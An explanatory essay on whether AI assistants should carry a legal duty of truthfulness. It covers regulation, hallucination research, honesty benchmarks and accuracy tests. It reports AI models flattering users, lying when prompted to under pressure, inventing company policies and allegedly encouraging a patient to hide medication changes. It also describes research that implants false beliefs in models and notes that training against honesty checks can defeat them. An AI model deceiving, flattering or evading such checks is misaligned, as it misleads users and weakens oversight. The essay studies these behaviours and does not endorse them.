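# Should AI Assistants Be Legally Required to Be Truthful in Public Communication?

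## The question and the terms it uses

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers people in ordinary language on many subjects. Examples include ChatGPT and the AI-written summaries that search engines put above their results. Some of the answers are false, and lawmakers, regulators and scholars disagree about whether the companies behind these systems should be legally responsible when false or misleading answers reach the public. Supporters of a new legal duty differ over whether it should require truth, honesty or only reasonable care. Opponents doubt that any official body should judge what is true.

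The dispute reached agencies and courts in 2026. In July the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed treating some undisclosed distortions of AI output as deception and invited public comment (FTC, 2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on October 14 over the gap between its safety marketing and its design. The Texas attorney general alleges that the company sold ChatGPT as reliable even though it can output inaccurate information (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). People whom chatbots falsely accused of crimes have also sued, so far with little success (Mondaq, *When ChatGPT Lies*). All of these actions rely on older law about trade practices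 or reputation.

### Who stands behind an answer

Three parties are involved in most answers. The provider builds the assistant and offers it to others. The deployer puts it to use, as an airline does when it adds a chatbot to its website. The user asks the question. One company can be both provider and deployer. OpenAI, for example, builds the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide the possible duty-holders in much the same way and assume that the software cannot hold a legal duty of its own. Air Canada argued otherwise when a customer sued over a discount that its chatbot had invented. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and made the airline pay (PYMNTS, *Courts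 to Companies*, 2026).

The division matters most when someone proposes applying an existing profession's duties to AI. A chatbot that sorts patients by urgency does part of a clinician's job, so Wachter and colleagues find it fairly easy to justify holding the chatbot's provider to the clinician's duties. A general assistant answers questions on subjects as different as medicine, tax and history, so no single profession's rules fit it.

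### How a false answer comes about

Providers make an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, engineers fit a language model to a very large body of text, so that it assigns a probability to each possible string of words and can generate new text with similar statistics. Post-training turns that model into one that answers questions. OpenAI said in 2025 that its staff fine-tune the pretrained model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Part of the score can come from people who compare answers and mark the ones they prefer.

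Pretraining produces falsehoods even when the text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by linking the generation of text to an easier task, sorting strings into valid ones and errors. Take a test set in which half the items are valid text and half are random errors. Accept an item as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. An error that slips through carries only half the threshold's weight in the test. The model itself, however, produces that error with a probability above the threshold, so it weighs more than twice as much in the model's output as in the test. A similar argument covers valid items that the filter rejects, and together they give

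rate of errors in output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. V/E is small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When both are small, if the model would missort a tenth of the test items, roughly a fifth or more of what it generates will be wrong.

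Birthdays are hard for a language model because they follow no pattern, so it cannot infer a date that its training text does not give. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

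Such errors survive post-training more because of incentives than statistics. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance does, so developers who tune for the score train models to guess. Human raters also tend to prefer responses that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the causes of false output. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that agreed with users too readily. RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* notes that the update had looked good on its training signals.

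Engineers call a confident false answer a hallucination, which is roughly how OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines the word. Lawyers need a narrower definition that covers only false outputs caused by a model's technical limits, not by a design aim. Steering means that the provider designs the model to pursue an aim other than the one its users asked for or expect, such as promoting a sponsor or a political cause. The FTC's proposal depends on this difference. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a hallucination raises no legal problem by itself, but a deliberate and undisclosed choice to put another objective above accuracy does.

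Critics reply that no such line exists in how models are built. Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* argues that a model has no neutral state from which a developer could depart, because accuracy is itself the product of training, fine-tuning and instructions. That is correct as engineering, and the work of Kalai and colleagues lends it some support: if hallucinations persist because developers reward guessing, then a "technical limit" is partly a choice. Still, a wrong birthday and a secretly sponsored recommendation differ in what someone at the company intended, and courts are used to asking about intent. The difficult cases are the many in between, where a provider chose a training signal for another reason and got falsehoods as a by-product.

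A user may also ask for something false. A novelist may do so harmlessly, but a forger may want a fake press release. In *Truthful AI*, an early proposal for truthfulness standards, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) would hold the developer responsible if the system was not built to favour true statements, and the "principal", whoever instructs the system, responsible if the instructions caused the falsehood. They would usually punish no one if an outside source misled the system. That exemption can hardly apply when a shop's own out-of-date returns page misleads its assistant, because the shop is obviously to blame.

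### Four meanings of "public communication"

The phrase "public communication" has at least four meanings, and a single answer can be public in one of them and private in another.

Communication is most clearly public when its audience is open, as with a social network post that anyone can read. Wachter and colleagues note that the European Court of Human Rights looks at how many people speech could reach, and through what medium, when it considers whether a speaker is trying to force beliefs on others.

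People also call speech public because of its subject. An election or an epidemic is a matter of public concern even when two neighbours discuss it in private.

Another usage distinguishes public speech from speech that is part of a commercial transaction. A sales clerk who explains a refund is taking part in a transaction, while a columnist is not. US law calls speech that proposes a transaction commercial speech and protects it less. An assistant can produce both kinds of speech in one conversation. The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) made a related point to the FTC, writing that AI models serve many purposes, some of which amount to speech or editorial activity under the First Amendment while others do not.

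The newest meaning of "public communication" is one speaker holding millions of private conversations. Until recently, as Evans and colleagues observe, a writer had to choose between reaching many people and addressing each of them personally. A conversational system does both. It could also give falsehoods to the people who know least about a topic and the truth to those who know more, so that nobody able to spot the falsehood sees it. False news on social media spreads mainly through ordinary people sharing it, as Bajpai (2026) points out in *Not a Ministry of Truth*, so it leaves a trail. A false answer in a private chat leaves none until someone repeats it, which can happen quickly. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a company that makes coding software, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, but PYMNTS reports that the claim had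 spread across Reddit and Hacker News before the company's correction did.

A workable definition of public communication is statements to an open audience, or to a mass audience reached through private conversations, that are not part of a particular transaction. It is better not to define it by subject matter, because an official would then have to sort topics into public and private before anyone knew whether a duty applied.

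### The legal starting point

None of the main Western legal systems imposes a general duty to tell the truth. Americans who have sworn no oath are ordinarily free to lie, as FindLaw's *Under the Penalty of Perjury* puts it. Wachter and colleagues find that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects even incorrect statements, and that the European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no right to be protected from fake news. Bajpai likewise reads Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees free expression, as weighing against any general power to police truth. The law instead imposes particular duties. Fraud covers deceit for gain, perjury covers lies under oath, defamation covers false statements that damage a reputation, and advertising rules cover misleading claims about goods. Alexander and Sherwin (2003), in *Deception in Morality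 and Law*, show that even within these fields the detailed rules often tolerate deception, including outright lies. They suggest that regulation may cost too much, that disapproval and loss of reputation may work better, or that some deception may do good. The particular duties still apply to people who use AI systems, so an advertiser is responsible for false copy whether an employee or a model wrote it. But they leave a gap for the provider of a general assistant, which occupies none of the roles to which they attach.

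### Four test cases

Four invented cases, the first two of them with relatives in real disputes, show how differently that gap can look.

In case A, a shop puts an assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she can return a coat after wearing it, and the assistant replies that she can within 60 days. The shop has no such rule, and it knows its own rules, so the true answer is not in doubt. Air Canada's chatbot made the same kind of mistake when it told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a full-fare ticket. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

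In case B, a father asks a general assistant how much fever medicine to give his child, and the answer states twice the safe dose. He uses the provider's assistant directly, not through a shop or clinic. The nearest real dispute is more serious. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (2026) reports that on October 27, 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide this from her doctors. She died in February. OpenAI responded that the case involved an older version of the product. The falsehood in case B is easier to prove, because the father complains of one wrong number rather than repeated reassurance.

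In Case C, an assistant with its own social network account replies publicly to anyone who addresses it. Someone asks when voter registration closes, and the assistant gives a date three days too late. Thousands of people may read the reply. It is easy to check against the official date, but a reader who misses the deadline loses a vote but no money, and may never trace the error to its source.

In case D, a student asks a general assistant about a disputed historical event, such as the causes of a famine, and the answer presents one school's account as settled. Even if every sentence is true, Wachter and colleagues would class the answer as careless speech, their term for confident output with subtle errors, omissions or bias, because it draws on a single viewpoint and leaves out context. The same answer could arise unintentionally, since a model most readily reproduces the account that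 appears most often in its training text, or through deliberate steering, and the student could not tell which from the wording. The FTC's example of steering, according to Mondaq, is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in a factual answer.

The cases fall differently under the four meanings of "public":

| Case | Open audience | Public concern | Outside a transaction | Mass private conversation |
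|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refund rule | No | No | No | On a small scale |
| B. Medicine dose | No | Arguable | Disputed | Yes |
| C. Voting deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D. Historical event | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

The disputed entries depend on what counts as the transaction. Either the father or the student may pay for the assistant, even though neither is buying medicine or a history book from the provider. The FTC's theory starts from the promises companies make when they market the assistant. On that theory, if the provider built a one-sided history into the assistant and didn't disclose it, that is a defect in the product it sold the student.

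## Truth, honesty, non-deception and care as possible legal duties

A legislature that wanted to close the gap around general assistants would first have to decide what to require of them. People easily confuse the five candidate duties because an ordinary lie usually breaches all of them.

- Truth: the assistant never states a falsehood.
- Honesty: the assistant never asserts anything that it does not believe.
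- Non-deception: the assistant never causes a false belief, whether by a false statement, a misleading true one or an omission.
- No negligent falsehoods: the assistant never states something unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.
- Reasonable care: the provider takes sensible precautions over accuracy, such as testing the assistant, keeping its information current and making it signal doubt.

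A company would be liable for breaching any of these duties, but only the duty of care concerns how the company behaved. A careful provider does not breach it even if its assistant gives a false answer. The other duties concern what the assistant told the user.

The non-deception duty could be defined by an assistant's effects or by its intentions. As worded above, it covers any false belief that the assistant causes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a narrower definition, adapted from the psychology of human deception, which covers only deliberate attempts to conceal or fabricate facts in order to produce a belief that the model itself considers false. Enforcing that version means proving what the model believes and intends. The wider version needs no such proof, but it would make a company liable whenever an inattentive reader drew the wrong conclusion. A court could limit that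 liability by asking what an average user would conclude, much as Wachter and colleagues do when they decide whether an answer counts as a factual claim.

### What "truthful" and "honest" mean

Evans and colleagues express truth and honesty in logical notation and add a third property, being undeluded. Here S is any statement, ∀S means "for every S", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right".

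Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))

Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))

Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S))

An honest system states only what it believes, so it is truthful if all its beliefs are true. If some are false, it will pass them on. A truthful system can, in principle, be dishonest. If it wrongly believes that a bridge is closed but tells a driver that the bridge is open, its statement is true but dishonest. No system could be right by such accidents for long, so Evans and colleagues treat truthfulness as the more demanding property.

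A system that never states or believes anything satisfies all three definitions. A law based only on them would therefore favour an assistant that refused every question. Evans and colleagues propose that developers raise both the probability that what the system states is true and the probability that it states a given truth when asked.

A lie usually means a false statement that the speaker does not believe. Evans and colleagues instead define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Suppose a shop trains its assistant on sales alone, and the assistant learns to tell customers that every coat is waterproof. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the assistant believing anything. The evidence of a lie would be that the claim stayed the same if the coats changed but the incentive did not, and disappeared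 if calling coats waterproof stopped increasing sales.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether GPT-4o's excessive agreement with users benefited OpenAI or only pleased the user for a moment. Proving a lie would also require working out what the training had selected for. The rule that Evans and colleagues propose would make this unnecessary, because it covers every falsehood that an AI system could have recognised, whether or not it was a lie.

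### Judging the statement instead of the belief

Evans and colleagues' first objection to a legal duty of honesty is that violations would be hard to prove. A developer that wanted its assistant to be able to lie could make the system so opaque that no inspector could tell what it believed. Training might also make a system opaque unintentionally, if the system scored better by evading the honesty check. One solution would be to certify only systems whose beliefs inspectors could read, but the expense and restrictions might deter many developers.

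When they wrote this in 2021, it was unclear whether a language model had beliefs. Researchers have since found ways to test for them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a factual question three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then ask about the same matter in a setting that encourages lying, and compare the response with that belief. Across 27 models, all now superseded, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A provider could therefore do better on a duty of truth while doing worse on a duty of honesty.

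Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, could account for its answers to many different questions about the same uncertain fact. They used 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Asking a capable model for a probability also gave a fairly good measure of the hidden number.

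Outsiders can run some of these tests. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares a model's stated beliefs with its decisions using only its outputs, so the method also works on closed commercial models. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can do more. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used that activity to train classifiers that could distinguish a lying denial from an honest one with the same wording.

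These results weaken the premise that nobody can verify a machine's beliefs, at least for capable models and plain factual questions. Verification is harder when somebody has a reason to hide the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that questioning a model may fail while it is keeping up a lie. Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise, and they thought this was better described as a changed belief than as a lie. Commercial assistants normally work under instructions that the customer never sees. If a shop's instructions contain a false returns policy, its assistant may be honest in repeating it.

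Evans and colleagues note that a future product may consist of many AI systems with no clear boundary between them. They compare it to a company that lies when its spokeswoman sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, even though she herself is not lying. A legislature could treat the whole product as one speaker, so that a search summary would be dishonest if any component had marked the claim as false. That rule would give providers a reason to remove the component that checks claims.

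Their most original objection is that when a falsehood is advantageous, a system can comply with an honesty rule either by not stating it or by coming to believe it. Training that rewarded both honesty and a particular false statement would push the system towards believing that statement. A developer could also implant the belief deliberately, most easily if it could change the system's beliefs for a single conversation.

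This was speculation in 2021, but *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that beliefs can be implanted in a model. For each false claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the claims carried over into other tasks, for instance whether a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would put that temperature in the code for a smart oven. Subtle falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, generally did carry over. Most also survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out the contradictions. Absurd claims held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false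 when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The method therefore works best on the falsehoods that the public is least able to spot.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came close to changing a model's beliefs on demand. For use in safety testing, they tried to train a model to accept any false fact placed in a marked part of its instructions. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning its source rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Words such as "false" or "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity no more than when it recalled true facts. However, the models were small, and the belief gave way more easily under challenge than one implanted by the method Slocum and colleagues used. Sutradhar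 and Roger also warn that further training against one of their measures of belief made that measure harder to trust. A regulator would have the same problem if providers trained assistants to pass its honesty test.

In both experiments, the researchers implanted the beliefs on purpose. Neither shows that ordinary training produces false beliefs that suit the company, so that part of the argument remains a conjecture. A company could implant false beliefs deliberately, but a law could cover this by applying to the company's beliefs too. A company that generates thousands of false documents, or writes a false fact into its assistant's instructions, knows what it is doing. The loophole exists only if the law is solely about the assistant's beliefs. Proving what the company knew would still require its training data or hidden instructions, whereas anyone can check whether a coat is waterproof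 by spraying it with water. This is the best reason for judging statements rather than beliefs.

A rule against all falsehoods would punish errors that nobody could have avoided, so Evans and colleagues propose a rule against only negligent falsehoods. Evaluators would first decide whether the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, given its subject and how confidently it was worded. They would then decide whether an AI system could have recognised this from the information available at the time. For this second step, they might compare the answer with other assistants' answers in very similar situations, or have a set of benchmark systems score its accuracy. They would ignore how capable the assistant being judged was, since companies would otherwise gain by deploying one that looked weak.

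"Negligent" here depends on how other assistants would have answered, whereas in ordinary law it describes someone's conduct. A provider that had taken every precaution could still be in breach if its rivals' assistants would have answered correctly. An error common to all assistants might not count as negligent at all. That is a serious weakness if they all learn from much the same text, and Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators might then have to build their own comparison system.

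### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues' concept of careless speech belongs with the care duty. It covers answers to prompts that need factual information, when the average user would reasonably take the answer as true. Even a request for the best way to cook a steak is such a prompt, because answering it requires facts about cooking. To count as careless speech, an answer must also have at least one of seven defects. It may contain errors or inventions, draw on a single viewpoint, omit context that the reader needs, or give no sign of uncertainty. It may also cite no sources, cite sources that were not used to produce it, or summarise a source wrongly.

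The idea draws heavily on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to influence an audience and does not care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt considered this indifference a greater threat to truth than lying. Wachter and colleagues think the account fairly describes a language model that merely continues text according to frequency. It fits commercial assistants less well, because providers also train them for accuracy, helpfulness, safety and commercial appeal. Wachter and colleagues do not think a model can care or fail to care, and they attribute the carelessness to the provider's design decisions.

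Wachter and colleagues hold that subtle errors do more damage to knowledge than obvious ones. Providers can train a model not to deny the Holocaust, and a reader may notice a wild invention. But only an expert is likely to spot a slightly wrong summary of a legal rule, and a confident tone can convince experts too. People repeat the error, companies train later models on the result, and the majority account gradually crowds out the others. They infer this from how the systems work rather than from measurements, and they accept that nobody can yet give a full account of the harm. They consider only harm to shared knowledge, on the ground that existing law already addresses injuries to individuals. Their ranking of errors therefore doesn't fit case B, where one gross error matters more to the child than any number of subtle ones.

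Taken literally, the definition of careless speech is very wide. It covers an assistant that correctly gives 1963 as the year of President Kennedy's assassination without citing a source, because an authoritative answer without a source is one of the seven defects. Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a given output is careless speech. The concept works better as a description of what providers should design against than as a test of liability for a single answer, and the statute they propose would accordingly require providers to minimise careless speech.

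### Hard cases

Nine examples show where the duties part company. "By effect" and "by intent" refer to the two versions of the non-deception duty.

| Example | Truth | Honesty | Non-deception | No negligent falsehoods | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction: a story about a dragon in Paris | Breached if read literally | Breached if read literally | Met | Breached if read literally | Met |
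| White lie: telling a baker that her sunken cake looks perfect | Breached | Breached | Breached | Breached | Probably breached |
| Simplified teaching: electrons circle the nucleus like planets | Breached without a caveat | Breached without a caveat | Arguable | Breached without a caveat | Met |
| Misleading truth: "Most people who take this pill lose their cold within two weeks" | Met | Met | Breached | Met | Probably breached |
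| Outdated fact: naming a mayor who left office last week | Breached | Met | Breached by effect, not by intent | Met, unless the assistant could easily have checked | Depends on updates and warnings |
| Refusal: "I don't discuss my user's health" | Met | Met | Usually met | Met | Met |
| Divided experts: "Raising the minimum wage costs no jobs" | Unknown | Met if believed | Breached by effect | Breached | Probably breached |
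| Case B: twice the safe dose | Breached | Met if believed | Breached by effect, not by intent | Almost certainly breached | Depends on testing |
| Case D: one school's history as settled | Met if each sentence is true | Met if believed | Breached by effect | Probably met | Breached if providers must prevent careless speech |

Cases B and D call for different duties. The dose is the most dangerous of the nine answers, but an honesty duty would not cover it if the assistant believed the number. A truth duty would cover the dose but might not cover the history, where the fault is what the assistant leaves out. Of the five duties, only non-deception by effect plainly covers both, but it would also make a company liable when its assistant names last week's mayor. Under an honesty duty, the company would rightly not be liable for that answer, because, as Smith and colleagues note, a model whose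 knowledge stops at a certain date is mistaken about later events rather than lying.

A refusal to answer complies with nearly every proposed duty, but only if it is worded accurately. An assistant that replies "I don't know" when it does know makes a false statement about itself.

Evans and colleagues propose that when experts disagree, evaluators should penalise overconfidence without deciding who is right. An unqualified claim about the minimum wage would fail, but an assistant could say that most studies seem to find small effects and that many economists read the evidence differently. The same principle would let an assistant say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. A company could use such hedges to promote a falsehood for years. Evans and colleagues suggest that a standard might require an assistant to state the consensus whenever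 it departs from it, which would help where a consensus exists.

### Questioning the assistant about its answer

The claim about the cold remedy is true but misleading, because most colds clear up within two weeks anyway. Evans and colleagues accept that a rule against false statements would miss it. They suggest that users could expose such answers by questioning the assistant about its earlier statement, which they call truthfulness amplification. A customer might ask whether she would change her mind after a day's research, or whether independent auditors would judge that the assistant had misled her. The assistant would then have to admit that its claim was misleading, refuse to answer, or state a falsehood, which the rule does cover. A narrow rule against false statements could therefore address some of the deception that a broader rule would cover.

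Follow-up questions can also expose honest mistakes. Anyone who had asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday a second time would have received a different date and known that it was guessing. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that a model is right, because a model with a deeply implanted false belief, like those Slocum and colleagues produced, would probably repeat the error and defend it.

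The main weakness is that someone has to be suspicious enough to ask, and the father in case B has no reason to be. The replies may also be hard to check, especially when the question is about the assistant itself, such as whether it chose its words to persuade. Evans and colleagues propose using the same technique before release. An automated questioner would follow up the assistant's false answers, and the assistant would pass only if it did not defend its mistakes with further falsehoods. This is a weaker standard than truthfulness, but a tester can check it without knowing what the system believes or intends.

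### Useful falsehoods

A strict duty of truthfulness would forbid some falsehoods that do good. People may tell white lies without legal consequence, but Evans and colleagues want a stricter standard for machines, so they have to explain how it would treat useful falsehoods. Their answer depends on whether a falsehood still does good when the audience knows the truth. A reader can enjoy a story about a dragon knowing that dragons do not exist, and a pupil can learn from the planetary picture of the atom even if the assistant has called it a simplification. In such cases a caveat is enough, because the statements are not false in the context it sets. The caveat must cover only what the audience expects it to cover, so an assistant that announces a story cannot use that announcement to justify a falsehood a week later.

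Caveats on every sentence would be tiresome, and readers might skip them as they skip terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect the market to limit such caveats, since users will prefer assistants that can make a plain claim and stand by it.

Other falsehoods work only if the audience believes them. Evans and colleagues mention protecting a whistleblower's identity, undercover police work, and a psychiatrist who misleads a patient to prevent self-harm. To keep secrets, they propose that an AI refuse to answer, and do so consistently. For example, if an employer asks a worker's personal AI assistant whether she is ill, the assistant must decline every time, because declining only when she is ill would reveal her illness. Social norms, or even a law, could also discourage employers from asking.

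Where refusal is not enough, they would permit closely supervised exceptions. For example, a court order might allow the police to use an untruthful system undercover. They add that the systems should be truthful about when, in general, they may state falsehoods, so the public knows the limits of the guarantee.

None of this justifies the white lie. If the assistant won't comment on the cake, the baker will guess why, and nobody will seek a court order over it. The loss is small, because the assistant can still truthfully tell her that a sunken cake usually tastes fine. The psychiatric example is harder, since a refusal could put the patient in danger. An exception for such cases would require somebody to decide, before the conversation began, which patients an assistant may mislead.

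## How often assistants mislead and how far people rely on them

A legal duty on providers makes sense only if assistants mislead people often enough to matter, people act on the answers, and providers could do better.

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), object to measuring how often assistants mislead at all. They told the FTC in July that a single fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but that accuracy has no clear meaning for a model's behaviour as a whole, just as it has none for a search engine's algorithm. No assistant has a single error rate, but testers can still give one a fixed list of questions and count the wrong answers. The count describes performance on that list, and published error rates differ widely partly because they come from different lists.

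### Errors in answers about the news

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, found that 45% of the 2,709 answers the journalists rated had at least one significant problem.

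The 45% figure combines several kinds of fault. Sourcing problems, such as citing a page that does not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini raised the total considerably, because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, against 24% or fewer for each of the other assistants. The relevant figure for a duty of truth is therefore nearer 20% than 45%, though a duty to prevent careless speech would cover most of the rest.

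The design may also have raised the numbers. The journalists told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, then judged how well the assistants had treated it. Broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to make their content more prominent. Some questions had no simple answer. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 40% of the answers on whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

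Assistants were already improving by then. The BBC had run a similar test earlier, and the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between its two rounds. Tests from 2026 better reflect current assistants, and their results are mixed.

For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* that the answers were usually right and that the assistants resisted well-established misinformation. Many of the errors concerned things that had changed. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several assistants correctly said on some days that England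 last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but gave 2022 on other days.

In one of its errors, Gemini gave a plausible but wrong number when Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 July arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to August 1, so its answer of 12,210 wrongly included the people who arrived on August 1. The arithmetic was right and the official figure was available, so few readers would have had reason to doubt the answer.

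Assistants do worse on false claims that have just begun to circulate. Since February 2026, Full Fact has also asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about such claims just before publishing its articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Some corrected themselves within days, often citing Full Fact's article, but others repeated the error after the article appeared. The figure is a count of errors, not an error rate, and Full Fact chose the claims because they were misleading people.

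The failure rate depends heavily on the standard used. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Under a law that used the broader standard, almost all of these election answers would be defective.

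Assistants did better in the other test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that the American broadcaster wrote with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Each contained a false story that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

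NPR also tested ordinary search engines on the stories, which makes its test the most useful comparison with what people used before. Chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI-written summaries above search results did so more often, although they too challenged the story in most cases. A rule that made providers withdraw their chatbots could therefore leave people worse informed about foreign propaganda, while the case for improving search summaries is stronger. None of these tests put the same questions to human advisers, so they don't show whether an assistant makes more mistakes than a pharmacist or a shop clerk.

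### Limits, incentives and steering

The legal significance of a false answer depends on whether it comes from technical limits, from what developers reward or from a deliberate aim to mislead.

Errors caused by an assistant's limits give the weakest grounds for liability, but they are hard to identify from outside. Gemini's wrong migrant figure, for example, seems avoidable only because we know that most of the other assistants gave the right number. A rule against negligent falsehoods would therefore probably cover it, but would tend to excuse the assistants that misjudged a picture nobody had yet debunked. A duty of care would apply to both errors, and the test would be whether the provider made its assistant consult current official sources.

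Errors from incentives are easier for providers to reduce. To stop test scores from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose that each test announce a confidence level, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing pays only for a model that is confident enough. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average instead of gaining 1/365.

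OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show how much declining to answer can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, its o4-mini model answered nearly everything and got 75% wrong. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. o4-mini had slightly more right answers, 24% against 22%, so it would rank first if only right answers counted. Both models are now old, and few users ask questions this hard, but the comparison shows that a provider can cut false answers by about two-thirds with almost no loss of correct ones, though users no longer get an attempt at every question. Providers seemed to be moving the other way in the EBU and BBC test, where the assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

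Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is another error that incentives produce. In one of the few direct comparisons with human advice, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. The 1,604 participants in its experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more.

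The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the FTC a more optimistic account. It said OpenAI changed an overly sycophantic model because the company believed its customers found it less trustworthy and less accurate. Cato treats this change as an editorial decision. But the experiments suggest that customers object to flattery only when it is obvious. Milder flattery makes a product more attractive, so competition alone is unlikely to remove it.

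The MASK benchmark tests for another kind of error, lying, and more accurate models tended to be less honest on it. Ren and colleagues wrote the pressure to lie into the prompts, so the results show how assistants behave when someone gives them a reason to lie, as a deployer's hidden instructions might. They are weak evidence of how often assistants lie when answering ordinary questions from ordinary users. Making assistants more knowledgeable won't stop them from lying, which is the best empirical argument for a duty of honesty alongside one of accuracy.

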